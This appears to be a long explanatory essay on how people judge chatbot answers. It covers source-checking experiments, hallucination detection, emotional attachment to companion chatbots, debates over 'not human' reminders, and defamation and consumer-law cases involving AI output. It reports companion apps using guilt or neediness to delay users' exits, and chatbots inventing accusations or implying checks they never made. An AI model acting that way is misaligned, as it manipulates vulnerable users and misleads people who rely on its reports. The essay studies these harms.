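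Even when answers came with sources, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants saw a wrong answer with sources 616 times. They opened a link in 154 of these cases and then gave the right answer in 57, or 37%. When they didn't open a link, they were right 24% of the time. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, which they may not have been, opening a link produced only about 20 extra right answers. Participants who opened a link and still answered wrongly may have misread the source or chosen one that didn't settle the question.

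Links provided some of their benefit even when participants didn't click them, because participants treated missing links as a sign that something was wrong. That rule is sensible only if links reliably accompany well-supported answers. All the links in this experiment were real and relevant, but a model can also invent a citation, as happened in the lawyers' cases. Links also made participants more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. A company could therefore make its assistant more persuasive by adding links, even if users don't open them.

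Questioning the chatbot seems to be a poor substitute for checking a source. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Half of the participants had technical knowledge of language models. The researchers then encouraged participants to ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, such as why its answer might be wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. In 11 cases, someone gave a right answer although ChatGPT's was wrong, and 7 of those involved checking a source.

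Visible contradictions also made people more careful. In the main experiment, 69.7% of participants still agreed with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One such answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for 3 of the 12 questions, so those questions may also have been easier.

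### Finding the doubtful answers

Since many users overlook contradictions, software could check for them. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Farquhar and colleagues on *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. If *p* is the share of answers with a particular meaning, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all meanings. Suppose the accountant's software asks for the deadline ten times. If all ten answers give the same date, the entropy is 0. If five give one date and five another, it is about 0.69, and the software could mark the date as doubtful.

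This works because models tend to hallucinate when they lack the relevant knowledge, so their invented answers vary. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the deadline changed after training, a model without access to the web might give the old date all ten times. Comparing several models, as the traffic-light ratings for physicians did, would catch some of these errors.

Cues about uncertainty also have to be understandable and closely related to accuracy. Bo and colleagues' highlighting marked words that the model had found improbable, but an improbable word may be one of several good ways to say something true. Blanchard and colleagues report that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Knowing where a system tends to fail also helps. For example, a tax assistant could warn that it often gets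 deadlines wrong for companies with unusual accounting years, so the accountant would know which clients' dates to look up.

Sometimes the most useful cue is a statement of what the system didn't do. Blanchard and colleagues include a study of AI-generated customer profiles that gave made-up answers to questions their data couldn't settle. Telling people that an answer had no data behind it affected whether they used it. For the accountant, the equivalent would be "I haven't looked this up". Blanchard and colleagues doubt that companies' assistants will make such statements unprompted, but software that can display a notice after a search could also display one when there was no search.

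## Emotional harm to people who know their companion is a machine

A notice that no search took place helps the accountant because she might otherwise think that one had. It doesn't prevent harms that arise without a false belief, such as the emotional dependency that concerns Friend and Goffin. People who talk to a companion chatbot every evening may know it is a machine and still rely on it, grieve when the company changes it, or find it hard to log off.

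### Attachment without illusion

In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher who has studied users of the companion app Replika, says that people formed long friendships and romances with it "fully aware of its status". *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes users who were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots were sentient or had rights. Knowing that a companion is a machine can itself be painful. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* quotes a 36-year-old man who knew that his Replika companion was virtual and that they might never hug, and who said, "That's what hurts most."

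None of these people mistook a chatbot for a person. But Laestadius adds that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". Some of the distress that researchers record may therefore come from a half-belief that the chatbot is sentient rather than purely from emotion, and researchers can seldom separate the two using forum posts and interviews.

### When the company changes the product

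*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, which examined two unpopular chatbot updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than its predecessor. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms like "depressed" or "can't cope".

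The timing makes it fairly clear that the updates caused the complaints, but it is less clear how much of the rise was grief, since customers complain about any product that gets worse. The researchers counted words and didn't assess anyone clinically, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably keener on it than most users. The posts don't show what each user believed about the chatbot, although *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises one clear case. A user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot recognised that it wasn't human, but still reacted with something like grief when an update made it distant.

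Even a temporary outage can upset people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, quotes one user who had a panic attack when the site was down, but notes that outages don't distress everyone.

De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, because it can give people a sense of security. The risk is that the company's decisions can then hurt them.

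### Dependence in a month-long trial

It is disputed whether such bonds amount to dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

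*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about cause. The researchers had 2,026 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All participants used the same model, but the researchers varied its warmth by adding a multiple, λ, of a *steering vector* to its internal activity. A steering vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, in this case seeking a relationship with the user. The model was warmest at λ = +1, with simulated emotions and claims of lived experience, and was cold and formal at λ = −1.

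The warm versions (all those with λ above zero) made participants sadder when conversations ended than the cold ones did, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, and this sadness grew over the month. The warm versions also gave people a stronger sense that the AI understood them, by 10.3 points, but that sense weakened every week, and faster with the warm versions. Participants grew sadder to leave the AI even as they felt less understood by it, which is hard to explain if attachment depends on an illusion of being understood.

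However, using a warm version for a month did make people agree more strongly, by 4.9 points, that AI is actually conscious, though most still doubted it. An informed user's beliefs about AI may therefore shift a little as she uses the product.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They found it in 23.4% of participants, but about a quarter would have shown it if wanting and liking had each risen or fallen at random, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 20 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics, it was about one more for every 12.

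At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. In a parallel study, only 28% of people who had used it once did, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random. On average, the warm versions didn't draw significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

The warm versions had no discernible effect on participants' emotional health (a difference of −0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) or social health. A month may be too short for harm to appear, and most participants were not lonely people who had sought out a companion.

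### Pressure to stay

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness, curiosity or another emotional tactic to delay the user's exit. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps evidently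 don't need these tactics.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had introduced as an AI companion. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Intention to quit such an app (0–100) |
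|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people only read the exchange, with a blander neutral goodbye.)

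The paper's headline figure is a 14-fold increase in engagement. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds and three messages longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to answer the more forceful replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

Many participants were also polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 43% of them the participant answered courteously, even though 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Like Nass's students, these people were polite to something they knew was a computer. This suggests that Heyselaar's failure to find politeness towards a desktop machine doesn't carry over to chatbots.

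But the experiment probably overstates the effect of emotional pressure. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while each of the others invited an answer. A harmless question, such as whether to save the chat, might also have kept people chatting for a minute. Paid participants may also have felt obliged to respond.

The tactic didn't seem to require a longer relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to quit the fictional company, so we can't rely on customers to punish companies for using the tactic that works best.

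An extra minute with Jessie is a trivial harm. The same pressure could matter more to somebody who has used a companion for a year, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test that. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, users described companions that often expressed needs, including one that constantly asked its user for reassurance that she loved it. It is unknown whether developers design this behaviour or models learn it during training.

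### Relief from loneliness

The same chatbots can comfort people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and other colleagues report experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the companion also relieved loneliness more than YouTube, video games or social media, while an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. These results give some support to those who defend giving chatbots a caring manner.

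Longer studies are less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that both results could be right, because a chatbot may ease loneliness briefly without reducing it in the long run. Warm versions of the AI improved people's mood during a conversation by about three points more than cold ones, but the advantage shrank over the month, and lasting wellbeing didn't improve.

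Surveys can't show whether companion chatbots cause emotional harm, because lonely people may seek them out. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing among people who disclosed more about themselves, but the most revealing conversations were often about distress that may well have existed beforehand. By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, especially among lonely people.

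*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, dependence or time with other people. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have caused this correlation, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

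Some of the social harm from AI may have little to do with a caring manner. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others. Most participants (84%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some participants said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A colder chatbot would presumably have taken over those tasks just as well.

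### The argument against reminders

Some American states now require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. In February 2026 Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may be useless or harmful. Their opinion paper draws on research about attachment and disclosure rather than on any trial of reminders.

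UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that people often tell a chatbot their secrets because it isn't human and so won't judge them or turn their school against them. Because sharing secrets strengthens attachment, reminding users that no human is listening could encourage disclosures that make them more dependent.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow directly. If a user already knows she is talking to a machine, a reminder can only bring that fact to the front of her mind, where it might make her feel safer or more distant. Some experiments suggest she would feel more distant. Participants wrote more to "Sam" than to "Chatbot D12", and Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt less close to an AI when they knew it was one. However, those experiments changed what people thought they were talking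 to, which a reminder to a Replika user would not do.

In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort in a chatbot but feel sad that it is artificial. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. Reminding such a user that the chatbot is artificial could make her feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a vulnerable user who hears that her companion isn't real in this world might think of suicide as a way to join it. In a final message, a young person who died had expressed a wish to join their companion. This shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder would provoke it.

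Laestadius also cites Replika users who reported feeling suicidal when their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. Such a sudden change is very different from a brief, expected notice. According to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, personal accounts of distress can't show how common it is or that AI caused it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object to reminding users at fixed intervals that they are talking to a machine, because a reminder may arrive while a lonely person is describing a crisis. They don't want to hide this from users, and Laestadius would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are.

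### The case for reminders

A reminder that a companion is a machine can help a user who already knows this, because it interrupts her. It gives someone three hours into a conversation an occasion to stop, which is roughly the opposite of what a manipulative farewell does. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature, lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of disengaging among the design features associated with emotional harm, but notes that there is little evidence of causation.

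Reminders may also help people who are becoming less sure that their companion is a machine, though a line of text won't cure a delusion. *Technological folie à deux* warns that chatbots may change the beliefs of people with mental illness, particularly if they are isolated and have trouble testing their ideas against reality. JCOTS mentions that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, beliefs about consciousness shifted slightly, which suggests that ordinary users could also experience a milder change in beliefs.

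Experts disagree about reminders. According to Kokal, an American Psychological Association panel encourages developers to include them, and Neuroscience News reports that researchers who study chatbot addiction think they could help. Reminders are easy to add, so even a small benefit would justify them if they did no harm, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo question whether they are harmless.

A prompt to take a break needn't mention that the companion is artificial, so it might provide much of the benefit of a reminder without the sadness. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) favours break features and gentle encouragement to reconnect with offline life, and warns that abruptly taking a chatbot away can hurt teenagers who rely on it.

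### A trial of reminders

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned companion users to receive or not receive reminders that their companion is a machine. The closest experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), studied persuasion. Of the participants who saw no AI label, 98% still knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so a label could add almost nothing to what they knew. About 30% of them mistakenly remembered seeing a label. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce persuasion. By analogy, companion users might benefit more from learning that an app is designed to prolong conversations than from another reminder that their companion is a machine.

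A trial of reminders could divide adult companion users at random into three groups:

- one that receives no messages;
- one that receives a prompt to take a break after a long session;
- one that receives the same prompt plus a statement that the companion is an AI and can't feel human emotion.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of an interruption, and comparing the last two would show whether the statement adds to it. The researchers would record how long people talked, how much they confided, how sad they felt on leaving, how lonely they were and how much time they spent with others. They would also ask participants at the start and end whether they thought the companion had feelings. The trial should last several months because the effects Kirk and colleagues found changed from week to week.

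If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, people who see the statement will confide more or feel sadder than those who see only the break prompt, especially if they are lonely. If supporters are right, sessions will become shorter and fewer people will come to believe that the companion has feelings. If the two groups don't differ, a break prompt would do without the statement.

Each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people per group, or 4,700 across three groups. A study of that size is feasible, but it couldn't rule out serious harm, which is the gravest worry. Even if none of 1,570 people came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 520.

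Laestadius told Kokal that ethics boards would be reluctant to approve research on people in crisis, and that chatbot companies hold the data that could answer the question. A company about to introduce reminders could first switch them on for a random half of its users and compare signs of crisis in the two halves. It would need to let outside researchers monitor the results, stop if the reminders were hurting people, and commit in advance to publishing whatever it found.

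## What the law assumes users know

Several legislatures have made reminders compulsory without waiting for such a trial. In writing these rules, they made assumptions about users, for instance that people forget they are talking to a machine. Judges and regulators make similar assumptions when a company argues that its users knew AI makes mistakes. They have reached very different conclusions, partly because some were protecting the user and others were protecting someone the AI had described falsely.

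### A journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, gives a user's knowledge more weight than any other case so far. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, he already had a copy of the complaint, and ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it responded that it had no internet access and couldn't read the document. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, which said the foundation was accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money.

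The accusation was a hallucination. Riehl established this within an hour and a half, and there was little sign that anyone else had seen the accusation. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. It relied on several things that Riehl knew:

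- OpenAI had warned him repeatedly, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT can be inaccurate.
- He had used ChatGPT before and knew that it sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses".
- ChatGPT had just responded that it couldn't open the link, and that its training data ended before the foundation filed the lawsuit.
- He knew about the lawsuit from other sources.

Like Riehl, the accountant has seen the warnings and come across false answers, but she doesn't have the tax authority's calendar at hand. Her assistant also claimed to have checked, whereas ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read the document. The ruling is therefore good support for the idea that specific information protects a user, but much weaker support for the idea that a general warning does.

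The court also assumed that informed users check AI output, saying that a user like Riehl would not have believed it "without attempting to verify it". Riehl did check, but the lawyers whom other courts have fined for filing AI fabrications often had not checked theirs, even when they knew the risk.

Walters would have lost even if Riehl had believed every word, because the court gave two further grounds. Walters admitted he had suffered no damage, and he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. On fault, his lawyer argued, as quoted in the ABA Journal, that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. The court counted OpenAI's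 warnings as evidence of care, so the warnings helped the company on this ground as well.

Because the ruling rested on three independent grounds, it is hard to tell how much the warnings would count alone. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the case offers limited insight because the claim was so weak. But the post adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody will be able to win one over a chatbot's output.

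### Readers who might have believed it

Defamation law protects the person a statement is about. The reader's knowledge matters only because someone who disbelieves an accusation is unlikely to think worse of its target. The Georgia court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had treated Riehl properly, and the result could be different if the reader knew less. Inforrm, a media-law blog, predicts harder cases when people rely on an AI's statement or the statement spreads widely. It also predicts that as people trust AI more, judges will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doubts its output.

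In one pending case, readers apparently did believe the output. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers of Wolf River Electric cancelled their contracts in late 2024. According to the company's complaint, former customers said they had read in Google searches that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. If Wolf River can prove its account, it will have the evidence of damage that Walters lacked, and Google could hardly argue that nobody took the claims as fact.

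A Delaware court has since refused to follow *Walters* at an early stage of another case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products falsely described him as a rapist and a convicted criminal, among other things. Google asked the court to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, arguing that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person would rely on such output. Judge Adams (2026) declined in July. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. The court also couldn't yet tell what Google's disclaimers contained, how prominent they were or who had seen them, so it left their effect to be decided on evidence.

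The cases differ in two other ways. Starbuck says he complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two letters from him shortly before the statements he is suing over. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a weaker defence for a company that was told about a particular mistake and didn't correct it. He also alleges that Google designed its AI to defame people like him, and Google cited no case on whether a disclaimer can excuse a deliberate falsehood.

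Starbuck's evidence for that design is the chatbot's output, which "admitted" to an engineered bias. He also relies on the chatbot's output for the claim that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him. This is the same mistake as treating "Gemini confirmed" as evidence of what is in Gemini's training data. The judge accepted both allegations for now only because a court must assume at this stage that a plaintiff's factual claims are true if they could possibly be. Google had to argue that its chatbot's output about itself is too unreliable to believe.

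If the figure were right, it would show why one informed reader can't settle the matter, since even if 99% of those people dismissed what they read, more than 28,000 would not have. But the ruling is weak evidence of who will win. The Georgia court in *Walters* also refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported, and OpenAI won 16 months later. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended in a settlement, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so it produced no ruling on disclaimers.

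### What German judges expect of searchers

A court in Munich has rejected the argument from users' knowledge outright. A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "yes" and described dishonest subscriptions and frequent changes of name. It confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publisher at all.

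Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference. People are normally responsible for a false statement even if a reader could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. The overview was likewise complete in itself, and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable.

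The court added that if everyone regarded the overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that an AI company no longer vouches for its product's answers once users know the product makes things up. A company can't easily sell a product as a way to save time and also defend it by saying that users should redo the work themselves.

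The judgment contradicts *Walters* less directly than it seems to, because the German publishers sought an order for Google to stop, which doesn't require fault. Google had also received complaints in February but hadn't checked the overview against its sources. The court ordered it not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal.

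Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same kind of user. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges thought people understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, so they declined to treat the summaries as Google's own statements. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, which may partly explain the difference. By late October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026).

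Neither court based its assumptions about users on an experiment. The best available evidence supports the Munich court on one point, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. The Berlin court may still be right that users know where the summaries come from, but users can know this without knowing whether a summary is faithful to its sources.

### A customer who relied on the answer

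Moffatt v. Air Canada is closer to the accountant's case because the user was the one who complained. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower fare after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought the ticket, and the airline refused the refund.

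Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. According to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, the airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal called this a remarkable submission. In February 2024, the tribunal found that the airline had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and had failed to do so. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

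Air Canada's link gave Moffatt a way to discover the error, and Google had also given users a way to do so in the Munich case, but both companies were still held responsible for the statements. Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of the airline's website was less reliable than another. But an accountant who has read dozens of reports about hallucination has some reason to doubt her AI assistant, so a court might find it less reasonable for her to rely on it.

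Two other differences would help the company that made her assistant. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy, which customers expect an airline to know, whereas a general assistant answers questions about other organizations' rules. The tribunal also left open what effect a disclaimer could have had. Air Canada mentioned contractual terms but didn't produce them, so the tribunal found that it had "not proven a contractual defence" (quoted in Low, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Low doubts that such a term would have survived scrutiny against a consumer anyway.

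*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on automated tools. The decision comes from a low-level tribunal, and other courts needn't follow it.

A newer lawsuit could test how much a user's knowledge counts against him when the stakes are higher. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. If the case reaches a decision, the court may have to consider whether ChatGPT's manner made it more reasonable for him to rely on the advice despite the warnings.

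### Italy's warnings beside the chat box

Regulators can act before anyone has lost money. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated how three companies informed consumers about hallucinations: the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and the company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It closed all three cases in April 2026 after the companies made binding commitments, without finding that any had broken the law.

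In Mistral's case, the authority was mainly concerned with where the company disclosed the risk of errors. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026), a law firm's note on the decision, explains that Mistral already did so in its terms of service and help centre. The authority thought users might not see the disclosure there, and alleged that they had not received clear and immediate information.

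The companies agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, and to give clearer warnings before people register or pay. Mistral's English wording is "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses". Mistral also promised to make its terms easier to find on its homepage, at login, during registration and in app stores. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it passes on other chatbots' answers without combining or processing them.

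Unlike the others, NOVA AI's explanation covers what the system does *not* do. Without it, someone who asks several chatbots the same question through one app might assume that the app has compared their answers. Mistral's warning is almost identical to the ChatGPT warning that made no detectable difference to medical students' decisions. Moving it from the terms of service to the chat window makes people more likely to see it, but doesn't help them tell a wrong answer from a right one.

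ADVANT Nctm concludes more broadly that a system may be misleading if it leads users, even implicitly, to regard its output as reliable and does not clearly warn them. This is the firm's interpretation, since the authority made no finding. If it is right, a system's confident manner is a reason to warn users, but the company does not have to change that manner.

DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, while acknowledging that no current technology can prevent them entirely. Fewer errors would benefit even users who never read a warning. But DeepSeek did not commit to a particular error rate, so it may be hard to tell whether it has kept this promise.

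### Telling people that it is a machine

Identity disclosure rules address the first of the accountant's three possible false impressions, that a person is answering. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use.

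An informed user is almost exactly the person the exception describes. Someone who opens an app called ChatGPT doesn't need a notice, and Article 50 doesn't entitle the accountant to one if her assistant is plainly software. The drafters evidently thought the rule's purpose was already met when a person knows she is using an AI. That is reasonable for this article, which doesn't address accuracy or apparent sympathy. A company that complies with it must still meet its other duties, and the Munich court noted that the AI Act's complaint procedure leaves people's existing legal remedies intact.

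American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states that had passed companion-chatbot laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

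The states differ on how often companies must notify users. Some require a notice only at the start, while others also require one during long conversations. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours for users of any age. California requires one every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. For adults, California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, which is much like the European exception.

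A three-hour interval between reminders will miss many of the people it might help. Somebody who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with it and never reaches the first repeated reminder. The interval suits a user who has lost track of time in one long session, but not one whose dependence has grown over months.

Most of these laws probably don't cover the accountant. According to Tobey and colleagues, most apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over time, and all except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow uses. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition that covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

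### Limits on the performance itself

Other provisions limit what a chatbot may generate, regardless of what the user has been told. Washington's law requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states prohibit this only for minors. Washington's rule therefore applies even when the user is an adult who knows that her companion is software and wouldn't believe the claim.

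Some people might object that adults should be free to set up stories in which a companion chatbot plays a human character. Washington's law might cover dialogue in such a story, depending on what counts as expressly claiming to be human. A company could reduce the problem by having the chatbot break character whenever a user sincerely asks what it is.

Ten of the 12 state laws give minors extra protection, for instance against rewards that encourage constant use or messages that discourage them from seeking help from adults. Connecticut goes furthest, prohibiting a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

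A second New York law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, restricts much of what makes a chatbot seem human. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, lists 12 kinds of output that companies may not provide to minors. They include:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions;
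- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- presenting responses as the chatbot's own opinions;
- flattering the user or agreeing excessively;
- raising emotional subjects the user didn't ask about;
- using intimate details that the user revealed more than 12 hours earlier.

New York's law covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion products. Adults may still use the restricted features, including simulated emotion, once the company has established by a permitted method that they are adults. The law thus treats a child's knowledge that a chatbot is a machine as insufficient protection. The research on children that Bhat and Long cite supports this.

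Some of the wording may restrict useful language. An earlier draft referred to flattery that took priority over safety, but the final version dropped that qualification, so "That's a good question" could count as flattery. The ban on personal opinions could lead companies to remove "I think" from every answer, even where it shows a student that the answer is uncertain.

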